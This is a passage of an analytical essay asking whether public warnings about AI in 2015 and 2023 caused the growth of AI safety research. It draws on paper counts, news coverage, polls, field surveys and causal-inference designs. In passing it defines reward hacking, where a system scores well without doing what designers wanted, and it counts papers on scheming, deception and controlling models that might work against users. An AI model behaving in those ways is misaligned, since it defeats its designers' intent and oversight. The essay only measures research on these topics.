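The date fits the first wave of warnings very well, but the topics don't, so most of these researchers probably weren't responding to Bostrom or Hawking. Explainability, or making an AI system's decisions understandable to people, contributed most to the growth. The technical papers appeared most often in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems" were among their most common keywords. Juric and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to practical uses in areas such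 as medicine and transport.

Research on value alignment, the problem closest to the argument of *Superintelligence*, grew quickly, but it started from almost no papers and remained a small topic. Two other topics that matter mostly for very capable AI received even less attention. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and the other was whether people can safely interrupt a system. The growth in these topics is better evidence that the warnings had an effect than the overall total is, but it involved few papers.

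The timing of papers on AI ethics and AI policy matches the first wave of warnings less well. Papers on AI ethics had been increasing since 2003 and began rising sharply around 2010, years before the warnings. Papers on AI policy were rare until 2018.

Even for the technical topics, 2015 is suspiciously early for an effect of the open letter. Authors usually submit a conference paper months before it appears, after months or years of research. Much of the work published in 2015 must have started before the letter, and the Future of Life Institute's first grants came only in July. An effect of the letter or the grants should show up from about 2016 onwards.

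Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found growth in publications since 2016. They searched two databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed the citations of 11 influential papers, because a database search can miss important work. They found 2,783 papers this way and kept 383 after reading them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assumed that the spread of deep learning had "partially" caused the growth in publications, but they didn't test this. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a reliable classifier when some examples are mislabeled. Engineers had good reasons to study this whether or not anyone was worried about superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh welcomed the breadth because they wanted to show that AI safety is about much more than existential risk.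 But it makes the total less useful for judging the effect of the warnings, because much of the work counted has no plausible link to them.

A bigger problem is that the rest of AI grew too. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. All five grew much faster after 2015, and the number of authors began to climb as well. This includes web search, which nobody had warned could cause human extinction. Li and colleagues suggested deep learning, more data and free public datasets as likely reasons for the growth.

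The number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). One of the five did not take place in 2014, so the real increase was probably a little less than tenfold. A topic that kept pace with these conferences would have grown nearly tenfold in the decade after the first wave, even if no researcher had changed subject because of a warning.

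So a rise in the number of safety papers after 2015 proves very little. An increase in safety's share of AI research would be more informative, but neither of the two early counts was designed to measure that share.

### The rise after 2023

A much better series covers the second wave. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 accepted papers, first into broad classes and then by how central safety was to each paper. They didn't count papers that mentioned safety only in passing.

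| Year | All accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose about 38-fold in five years. To see how much of this was a change of subject, we can split the count into two parts:

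safety papers = all accepted papers × safety's share

The conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and safety's share was 13 times as large, which together produced the 38-fold rise in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282.

A topic's share of papers measures a shift in attention better than its paper count does, because share removes the effect of whatever made the whole field grow, such as more students, more money and larger conferences. For example, the number of AI ethics papers at the same conferences nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Their share rose only from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent, so most of the increase came from the growth of the conferences. Safety started with about a ninth as many papers as ethics and overtook it in 2025.

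These figures depend on how the language model classified the papers. A second model made the same decision 85 per cent of the time about whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. Because most papers passed, the two models would often have matched by chance. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the trend looks solid, since a looser count that included the doubtful papers rose in the same way.

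*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis of three machine-learning conferences, supports the trend. The number of safety papers there rose more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2026 and their share more than 25-fold, with especially rapid growth between 2023 and 2024. There were only nine safety papers in 2019, so a few more or fewer that year would change the multiples greatly. The conferences kept accepting 20 to 30 per cent of submissions, so a general fall in standards can't explain the rise.

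Growth looks much smaller under a broad definition of AI safety. ETO reported that publications grew 312 per cent, or roughly fourfold, between 2018 and 2023. Newer figures on ETO's *AI safety* page show growth of 66 per cent in the United States and 365 per cent in China between 2019 and 2024. If the American and British warnings were the main cause, one might expect publications to have grown faster in the United States than in China. However, China's AI research was expanding quickly in general, so the comparison is only suggestive.

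### Language models as a rival explanation

The sharpest proportional rise, from 160 papers to 580, came in the year after the pause letter and the extinction statement. That was also the second year after ChatGPT, when research on language models was growing quickly. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that fewer than 340 papers a year at five conferences had a keyword about language models through 2022. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, almost a fifth of all papers at those conferences that year.

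A topic can grow this fast without any public warning. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 27 in 2024 to 100 in 2025, but papers on retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a language model look up documents before it answers, rose slightly faster, from 22 to 97. Khanbayov and Kurban listed these topics because they were growing quickly, so the topics aren't a fair sample of AI research. But they do show that jumps this large are fairly common when a new technology starts to work.

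Between 2023 and 2025, safety's share of papers in Silva and Oduro's count rose more than fourfold, while language models' share in the other study rose about 2.4-fold. Safety therefore seems to have grown faster than language-model research as a whole, although the two studies cover different conferences. The letters might explain some of the difference, but the sudden appearance of chatbots with hundreds of millions of users might too, because it gave researchers new failures to study.

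The definition also raised the safety count when researchers switched to language models. Silva and Oduro classed research on fooling a narrow image classifier as reliability and research on fooling a language model as safety. This is sensible, since a language model can do far more harm if it goes wrong. However, a laboratory that studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and attacks on chatbots in 2024 would enter the safety count with little change in its interests.

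The topics of the new papers make me doubt that fear of extinction was the main reason for them. More than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, but by 2025 only a third were. The share about attacking, defending and restraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Companies with public chatbots need such research whether or not they fear extinction, at least to avoid embarrassment. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or controlling models that might work against their users.

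### Delay and work outside the conferences

Publication delay makes it harder to match papers with events. A researcher who read the extinction statement in May 2023 and started a project that summer would probably publish in 2024. So would many researchers who had tried ChatGPT the previous winter and spent a few months learning to work with language models. Yearly counts can't separate the effects of these two events, which came six months apart.

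Preprints should reveal a change sooner because authors post them online without waiting for reviewers. The compiler of the 2026 genealogy of the field searched the main preprint server for phrases specific to AI safety and counted each paper once. The search found 427 papers in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The number doubled in 2023, but the largest percentage increase came in 2024. Slow reviewing therefore accounts for only part of the delay, and researchers also needed time to start and finish new projects.

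Conference counts miss much of the field's most distinctive work. Juric and colleagues noted that many interesting ideas appeared only in blog posts and their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many people in the field discuss their work online. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research have released important studies of deceptive models as preprints or on their own websites, so the figure of 28 papers understates the amount of work on the most serious dangers.

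These omissions can also exaggerate growth. In 2014 most of the people working on superintelligence belonged to a few institutes and often wrote for each other online. If one of them later began submitting the same kind of work to conferences, the count would rise even though the amount of research had not. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but it matters most in the early years, when a dozen papers could change the trend.

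### How the research directions changed

The 2026 genealogy also records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as new organisations, publications and grants, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Philosophy, strategy and abstract theory accounted for 67 per cent of the events up to 2013 but 6 per cent from 2024 onwards. Technical safety's share rose to about 60 per cent.

The shift is real, but the percentages are uncertain. The first period contains only nine events, and the compiler searched recent years in far more detail than early ones. The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much was collected, so a chart of them can't show how fast the field grew or whether the first wave sped it up. The order in which new directions appeared is more reliable. The first technical ones became visible between 2015 and 2017, which is consistent with an effect of the first wave,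 but also with the arrival of deep learning.

The search terms distorted these counts too. The count for interpretability fell severalfold when the compiler stopped searching for the word "interpretability" on its own, which had brought in a great deal of ordinary machine learning. Wider searches for other directions raised their counts and gave a false appearance of growth.

Some research directions stopped being distinct safety topics because they succeeded. Training models from human feedback began as a safety idea and then became standard practice for chatbots. The genealogy's search found 25 preprints on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Many later authors just wanted a better product. Counting all their papers would make AI safety look much larger, but excluding them would leave out one of the field's most influential ideas.

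Other directions shrank as a share of safety papers. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning machine would behave, was MIRI's main subject and close to the concerns of the first wave. It fell from 18 per cent of safety papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences in 2020 to less than 1 per cent in 2025, although the number of papers changed little, from about six to about eight. Hardly anyone joined this line of research, while hundreds of people started to study chatbots.

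### Relabelling and lasting capacity

Authors have an incentive to relabel their papers when a subject becomes popular. A paper about making a model's answers more accurate can become a safety paper with one new sentence in the abstract, and both keyword searches and language models rely on the abstract. Silva and Oduro's rule that safety had to be a main aim probably removed some of these papers, since it cut the first selection of 3,172 to 2,182. But the model classified papers only by how authors presented their work, so it couldn't detect whether they would have done the same experiments under another name.

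One could test for relabelling by finding researchers who published their first safety paper in 2024 and comparing that paper with their earlier work. If the methods and problems were nearly the same, the label probably changed more than the research did. None of these studies made that comparison, so the amount of relabelling is unknown. I doubt it accounts for most of a 13-fold rise in share, especially since many of the new papers study attacks and safeguards that hardly existed in 2020.

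Even a genuine safety paper may add little research capacity. Roytburg and Miller found that 20,690 people wrote safety or ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, but only 4,564 (22 per cent) wrote more than one. Some of the others were newcomers who hadn't had time for a second paper. Many were probably students who helped with one project or researchers who usually work on something else.

Most of the new authors also seem to come from outside the network that built the field. McAleese counted about 600 full-time technical staff in 2025, less than half the number of safety papers that Silva and Oduro found that year, and a typical paper has several authors. The analysis of three machine-learning conferences also suggests this. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the project tracks, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The tracked groups were producing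 far more research, but their share had fallen from more than half to about 16 per cent.

This makes it harder to attribute the recent growth to a few committed donors alone. Warnings from famous scientists were expected to make the subject respectable and draw in outsiders, so the outsiders' papers could be a delayed effect. They could equally be a response to language models, which gave computer science departments something new to test. Finding out how much research capacity either cause created would require following these researchers for several years to see which of them kept working on safety and trained students to do the same.

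## Surveys and media measures: how much attention, and whom it moved

A public warning can bring outsiders into AI safety only if it reaches them, directly or through someone they know. News archives and polls show roughly how many people noticed the warnings. It is harder to tell whether that attention brought anyone into the field, and the best evidence comes from asking people who work in it how they got there.

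### Thirty years of The New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three online workers to read each one and mark its mood and any specific hopes or fears.

AI's share of the newspaper's articles began to rise steeply in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking and his co-authors published their warning. Fast and Horvitz didn't know why. They noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, which Horvitz had co-chaired.

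Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI from 2010 to 2015, and one 2015 article explained what worried Musk and Hawking. So the first wave probably changed what some of the coverage was about more than how much there was.

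Even then, the fear was rare. The workers found only 231 mentions in 30 years, or about eight a year, and some of those were mistakes. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if a single worker had applied it, and when they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Their definition also covered scenarios from films such as *Ex Machina*, so films may explain part of the trend. They found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, but films may have influenced those posts too.

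### The rise in 2023

AI was already a major news story when the pause letter appeared in late March 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November. Online news coverage rose sharply in January and February, when Microsoft built ChatGPT into Bing, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

The tone of the coverage changed as well. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares the kinds of situation described in news articles published before and after the chatbot's release. The share of descriptions involving a warning roughly tripled, and the share involving a risky situation rose by 87 per cent. Journalists also wrote more often about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they meant. However, AI appeared in only about half of the descriptions of risky situations. Because the comparison splits the articles at ChatGPT's release, it can't separate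 the letters' effect from the chatbot's.

Techdirt's *2023*, a critic's account of the year, describes a snowballing "headline competition" that followed one of the most-read stories in the history of The New York Times. TIME's 12 June cover read "The End of Humanity". If Techdirt's account is right, the letters gave editors more of what they already wanted to print, which would help explain the attention they got.

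Google searches about existential risk from AI jumped in the spring of 2023, around the time of GPT-4, the two letters and Hinton's resignation, and fell back later that year. Extinction became a regular but minor subject in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7 per cent of North American coverage of AI's dangers and 9.0 per cent of European coverage. In North America, risks to society accounted for 50.9 per cent, and legal risks and risks to people's rights for 32.9 per cent.

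Polls found that many people agreed with the second wave of warnings. Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,503 American adults for the research organisation Rethink Priorities on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the extinction statement. They estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common objection, raised by about 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change.

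These figures can't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because no one could poll the public on it before it was written. Rethink Priorities had polled 2,444 adults about AI risk on 14 April, but the pause letter was already out. Many people might have agreed with the same sentence in 2022 if asked.

### What warnings do to readers

Experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees a warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

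Researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions, or to read nothing. One group's headlines were about AI threatening humanity's existence, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

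The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing. A star marks an effect not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi reported no result.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
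| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

A warning about extinction makes people somewhat more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It doesn't reliably make them less worried about anything else. Only one result supports the "distraction" theory, a fall of 0.42 in the second study. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study showed a slight rise. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

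The effects might have been larger in 2014, when more people would have been hearing the argument for the first time. By February 2024 the participants had lived through a year of alarming headlines, and even those who read nothing in the experiment had probably seen some. Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on beliefs, though they also asked some participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action.

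Even if readers can easily worry about two dangers at once, a foundation or a parliament with limited money and time could still neglect present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the study, noting that its results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Funding for work on present harms did not obviously collapse in 2023. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's grants to the group from 2019 to 2021 had totaled about $1 million.

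Other researchers think talk of extinction fails for the opposite reason, that it doesn't move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, raised more concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see where they fit into a story about the end of humanity.

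This matters a great deal to a campaigner who wants a mass movement, but less for the growth of AI safety research, which had perhaps 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017. A message that leaves 99.9 per cent of readers unmoved could still transform a field that small if the rest include the right computer scientists and one or two billionaires.

### What the pause letter's signatories meant

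Signatures look like a better measure of commitment than headlines or polls, because signatories put their names to a specific demand. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), written for a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined what signatures on the pause letter meant. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews.

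Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought a pause was the wrong request. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, disagreed with both the request and the reasons given for it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

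They signed anyway because they wanted somebody to pay attention. Some hoped to alert regulators or the public, and others wanted to give AI companies an excuse to slow down. James Koppel, a software researcher, was mainly worried about human extinction and thought even a 1 per cent chance was too high. But a large majority did not expect the kind of apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Most interviewees brought up job losses, and several talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons or the power of a few large companies.

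The sample is small, and people who disagreed with parts of the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves. But FLI personally invited hundreds of researchers and industry figures to sign before it published the letter. If few of the early signatories were mainly afraid of extinction, the thousands who signed online later were probably no more committed to FLI's view of the problem.

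Even the number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at over 50,000 within two months, while FLI said in September that there were more than 30,000, perhaps because it had removed names it couldn't verify. Neither number measures how many people wanted to work on controlling advanced AI, and many signatories were in no position to do so. The interviewees included retired academics, law professors and chief executives. Struckman and Kupiec didn't ask on their forms whether signatories had changed their own research.

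The signatures are better evidence that concern about extinction had become more respectable. Vardi signed alongside people worried about extinction even though he thought the letter was mostly wrong, so he can't have expected signing to damage his reputation much. The fear of looking unserious that Karnofsky had noticed in 2013 had probably weakened. A doctoral student choosing a subject in 2023 could see hundreds of established names on a public list, but couldn't tell how many of them disagreed with the text.

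### Was the letter good publicity?

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the six-month pause letter, claimed in a press release that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" (*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI*, 2023). It listed later events, including hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But the list shows only that these events came after the letter. They also came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the EU had already drafted its law before the letter.

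The companies had not paused. Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, and he considered it a success because the dangers of AI had become a mainstream subject (The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*). Most of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees had said the same in April and May, before the six months were up, so this was probably not an excuse invented after the demand failed.

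Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) agreed the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Anthony Aguirre, the FLI director who organised it, told Axios he now saw the British summit planned for November as the best hope of slowing AI down. He thought the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from companies were "not nearly up to the task".

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, accused FLI of "virtue signaling" with its letter. He thought FLI had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help it would need. Hoffman had a commercial interest in avoiding a pause, and the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement only two months later. But that statement came from a different organisation and asked for much less, so he may still have been right about FLI.

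Other critics accused the signatories of hype, because a warning that AI might destroy humanity also makes AI sound powerful. If investors believed it, the letter could have moved more money into building AI than into making it safe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT drew the investment, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. This fits the order of events better, since the news coverage and Microsoft's rush to use ChatGPT both came before the letter. But if ChatGPT explains the investment, it may also explain much of the public concern, in which case FLI deserves less credit for that concern.

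### What people in the field remember

Open Philanthropy has twice asked people who work, or are likely to work, on long-term risks what led them there. In the first survey, in autumn 2020, 217 respondents listed the factors, such as a friend, a book or an event, that had most increased the good they expected to do in the world. About 62 per cent of the 867 answers didn't name a particular person, organisation, work or group (Open Philanthropy). Some people credited a supportive family or their own altruism.

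Among named influences, Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* attributes roughly 40 per cent of the credit to organisations, 30 per cent to conversations with particular people, 15 per cent to books and other writing, and 10 per cent to local groups and online forums. Nick Bostrom's works, Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the careers charity 80,000 Hours were among the most influential on several measures.

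The survey also covered how people first came across effective altruism or related ideas, including existential risk. A personal contact played some part in 36 per cent of cases, a class at school or university in about 4 per cent and a podcast in about 2 per cent (Open Philanthropy). Fewer people named Bostrom's work than named a class. Some named *Wait But Why*, a popular blog whose post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil.

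The median respondent to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered these ideas in 2015, the year of the open letter and Musk's donation. The way Open Philanthropy chose its sample could have produced that date even if the first wave had no effect. It invited people whose careers had come to its advisers' attention since mid-2017, and such people had typically known about the ideas for two to four years.

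The 329 people in the 2023 survey each listed their four most important influences without prompting. The table gives some common answers.

| Influence | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| The philosopher William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong, an online forum | 4% |
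| MATS | 2% |
| An online course on AI safety | 2% |

The published list includes influences that only five people named, but no open letter, news story or AI model release. This is fairly good evidence that the first wave did not have a large direct effect on the people surveyed. Only 12 of them mentioned Bostrom, while three times as many mentioned Yudkowsky, who was far less famous outside the field.

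The list is almost useless for studying the second wave, because people who already had a career in the field in 2023 had usually chosen it before the pause letter. Asya, the grantmaker who published the figures, also warns that some respondents came from organisations that recruit people into the field.

The larger surveys of effective altruists show a similar pattern. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6 per cent of respondents had first heard of the movement through a personal contact, 13.5 per cent through 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 per cent through a book, article or blog post. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people found AI safety. Surveys of training-course participants don't provide better figures. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, which uses data from one such course, covers what stops people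 from becoming AI safety researchers rather than what attracted them.

Surveys like these can detect a famous person's effect. The number of people who discovered effective altruism through podcasts rose sharply in 2020, after the broadcaster Sam Harris interviewed MacAskill and publicly promised to give to charity. About 60 per cent of those who named a podcast in that year's movement-wide survey named Harris's. A survey of people who entered AI safety in 2024 or 2025 might show a similar rise from Hinton's interviews or the extinction statement.

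It would need a wider sample, though. Open Philanthropy's surveys included some employees of AI companies, but mostly people its advisers or grantees already knew. A professor who started testing chatbots for dangerous behaviour in 2023 and had never met an effective altruist was unlikely to be invited. Researchers like this now seem to write most of the safety papers at the big conferences, and a famous scientist's warning would be most likely to reach them first.

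Even the people who did answer may not know what influenced them. A friend, a weekend workshop or a book is easier to remember than a gradual sense that the subject has become respectable. Someone who got *Superintelligence* from a student group, for example, would probably name the group rather than the publicity that had made the book famous. The results also depend on how Rose classified the answers. When a friend had merely recommended something to read, Rose usually credited the reading. Counting every case in which a friend played some part raised the share for personal contacts by about ten percentage points.

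## Testing cause: timing, comparison groups and rival explanations

A controlled experiment would be the best way to find out what the warnings changed, but it is impossible. Researchers would have to publish the January 2015 letter in a randomly chosen half of a set of identical worlds, then count the people working on AI safety in each world five years later. There is no good natural substitute either, because the letter went online for everyone on the same day, leaving no country or university without access for comparison. Hoes and Gilardi could run experiments on headlines only because they studied individual readers and could show them different headlines.

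### Before and after

When the University of Oxford announced its share of the 2015 grants, it wrote that the growth of Bostrom's institute "follows" his bestseller, which Musk and Gates had endorsed. "Follows" could mean that the growth came after the book or that it resulted from the book, which is harder to prove.

With only two or three events, it is very hard to prove that warnings caused a field to grow faster. Suppose a field's growth speeds up in about half of all years for reasons unrelated to warnings. There would then be a one in four chance of it speeding up after both the 2015 and 2023 waves by luck alone. Adding the 2017 Asilomar meeting as a third event only lowers that chance to one in eight.

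A before-and-after comparison also needs data from before the warnings. According to AI Impacts, spending on AI safety nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, but the figures start in 2014, the year the warnings began. They would look the same if spending had been doubling every year since 2010 and the warnings had changed nothing.

MIRI's budget grew by roughly 13 per cent a year from $541,080 in 2009 to about $1 million around 2014, then by about 32 per cent a year to $1.75 million by the end of 2016. Growth therefore probably sped up after the first wave, at least at MIRI. However, the 2014 figure is rounded, and a small change to it would alter both rates.

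An easy way to check any such result is to run the same analysis on an invented event and see whether it also finds an effect. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) does this for the effect of ChatGPT on scientific writing, using false release dates from January 2018 to January 2021. Writing style often changed after the false dates too, because it was already drifting, but the change was largest at the true date in 19 of 20 comparisons.

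McAleese's lists of AI safety organisations allow a rough version of the same check.

| Founded in | Technical groups | Policy, governance and advocacy groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 and 2020 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 23 | 6 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 25 | 18 |

As a check, the same before-and-after comparison can be made at the start of 2021, when famous scientists issued no warning. The number of new technical groups rose from 3 in the two years before that date to 23 in the two years after it, but barely changed around the real warnings of 2023. The number of new policy groups hardly changed around the 2021 date and tripled around the 2023 warnings.

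This is decent evidence that something in 2023 led people to found policy groups, and that the second wave did little to get new technical ones started, at least by the end of 2024. It can't separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT, which came out only months earlier. The lists also leave out many groups that have closed, so the count in the earliest row is probably too low.

### Designs that could separate the causes

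Nobody seems to have published a study of the AI warnings using either of the two standard designs for this kind of question. Studies of related subjects show what such a study would require.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements on both sides of an event and fits them with a line that can bend or jump at that point:

outcome = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the event

Here "after" is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and "time since the event" is 0 until the event happens. The number b is the trend before the event, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in the trend.

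*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) applies this design to em dashes in medical preprints over 24 quarters, with the break at ChatGPT's release. The share of preprints containing them had almost no earlier trend and did not jump immediately, but its slope then changed sharply. The share stayed around 4 per cent for three quarters after the release, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

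Scientific prose took about a year to change after ChatGPT came out, even though anyone could use it from the first day. New research takes much longer to show up in the records, so a delay of several years after a warning would not be surprising. By then, many other events could also explain a change. The early spending series has only four yearly points, one of them a forecast, which is far too few to estimate b, c and d.

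The other design, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a group that the event did not affect from the change in a group that it did:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

*Science under Threat?* (2026) uses it on working papers about gender, race and the environment to test whether economists changed their subjects after US officials banned certain words from federal grant documents. The effect remained after the study dropped papers that acknowledged federal money, which suggests that economists were censoring themselves and not just obeying the terms of a grant.

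A similar step would be useful for AI safety. If safety papers multiplied even among researchers with no money from safety funders, that money can't be the only cause of the increase. Counts from three machine-learning conferences already provide some evidence of this, since most of their recent safety papers had no link to a known safety organisation or funder.

The pause letter's effect would be especially hard to study because the letter came about two weeks after GPT-4. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) measures how Meta's release of the language model LLaMA affected research, and it avoids the effect of GPT-4, which came out only weeks after LLaMA, by using daily data that stop the day before GPT-4's release. A study of the pause letter couldn't stop there, and starting after GPT-4's release would leave only two weeks of data from before the letter, which is too short a time for researchers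 to change subject.

The 2015 letter is more promising because its signatures are public. A researcher could match university departments where a senior professor signed with similar departments where nobody did, check that both had published on safety at about the same rate before the letter, and see whether their rates later diverged. The weak point is that the professors who signed were probably already more interested in safety.

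### A bounded estimate for 2016

In one case the records allow a rough upper limit. The 2015 grant round awarded about $7 million. Farquhar, writing for AI Impacts, assumed that grantees spent 37 per cent of their grants in 2016. That is about $2.6 million, roughly 40 per cent of the $6.56 million he estimated for the whole field that year.

The estimate assumes that all 37 projects fit his definition of AI safety and that the average spending schedule is right for the round as a whole. He assumed that grantees spent nothing in 2015, but the Future of Life Institute (2015) expected most projects to start by that September, so some of the spending probably happened a little earlier. The size of the round matters less, since the share is still 37 per cent using $6.5 million, the lowest published total.

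Some of the projects would have gone ahead anyway. The table applies the judgements in Open Philanthropy's 2017 evaluation, treating every project as average in size.

| Projects that needed the round | Spending in 2016 | Share of the field's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 37 | $2.6 million | 40% |
| All except the 14 on policy or within effective altruism | $1.6 million | 25% |
| The nine judged unlikely to happen otherwise, plus the four best for the field's growth | $0.9 million | 14% |
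| Only the nine | $0.6 million | 10% |

So the round probably accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the field's research in 2016, measured by cost. It may account for a larger share of the spending. If MIRI would have done its project without FLI, using gifts from its usual donors, the FLI grant freed those gifts for something else at MIRI, and total spending on AI safety still rose by the full amount of the grant. If a university or government agency would have paid for a project, the grant may only have replaced money from outside the field.

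The warnings' credit for the round needs a further discount because Musk was himself warning about AI before he gave any money. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* that after much talk about AI, Musk "decided to actually do something about it". If there was an even chance that Musk would have given the same sum to the same kind of research without the letter or the conference, all the figures in the table should be halved.

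The estimate could still be much too low, because it leaves out everything Open Philanthropy gave later. The foundation's technical AI safety grants came to $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $13.2 million in 2017, not counting $30 million for OpenAI. Suppose the first wave brought this giving forward by a year, as Karnofsky's account makes plausible. Without it, the foundation would have given $1.19 million in 2016 and $6.56 million in 2017. That is about $12 million less over the two years, a difference well above the whole 2015 round. The estimate therefore depends more on when this one donor would otherwise have given, which cannot be measured, than on all the judgements about individual projects.

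### Better AI

Progress in AI is the strongest rival explanation for the growth of the field, but its timing fits some changes much better than others. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, more than a year after Musk's gift and eight months after FLI announced its grants, so it can't have caused either. The win might have encouraged Karnofsky to make AI risk a priority that May, though he had already been investigating the subject for two years.

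Progress in deep learning is a better candidate explanation for the first wave. Deep learning had outperformed older methods at recognising images since 2012, early enough to influence both the people who gave warnings and those who funded safety work.

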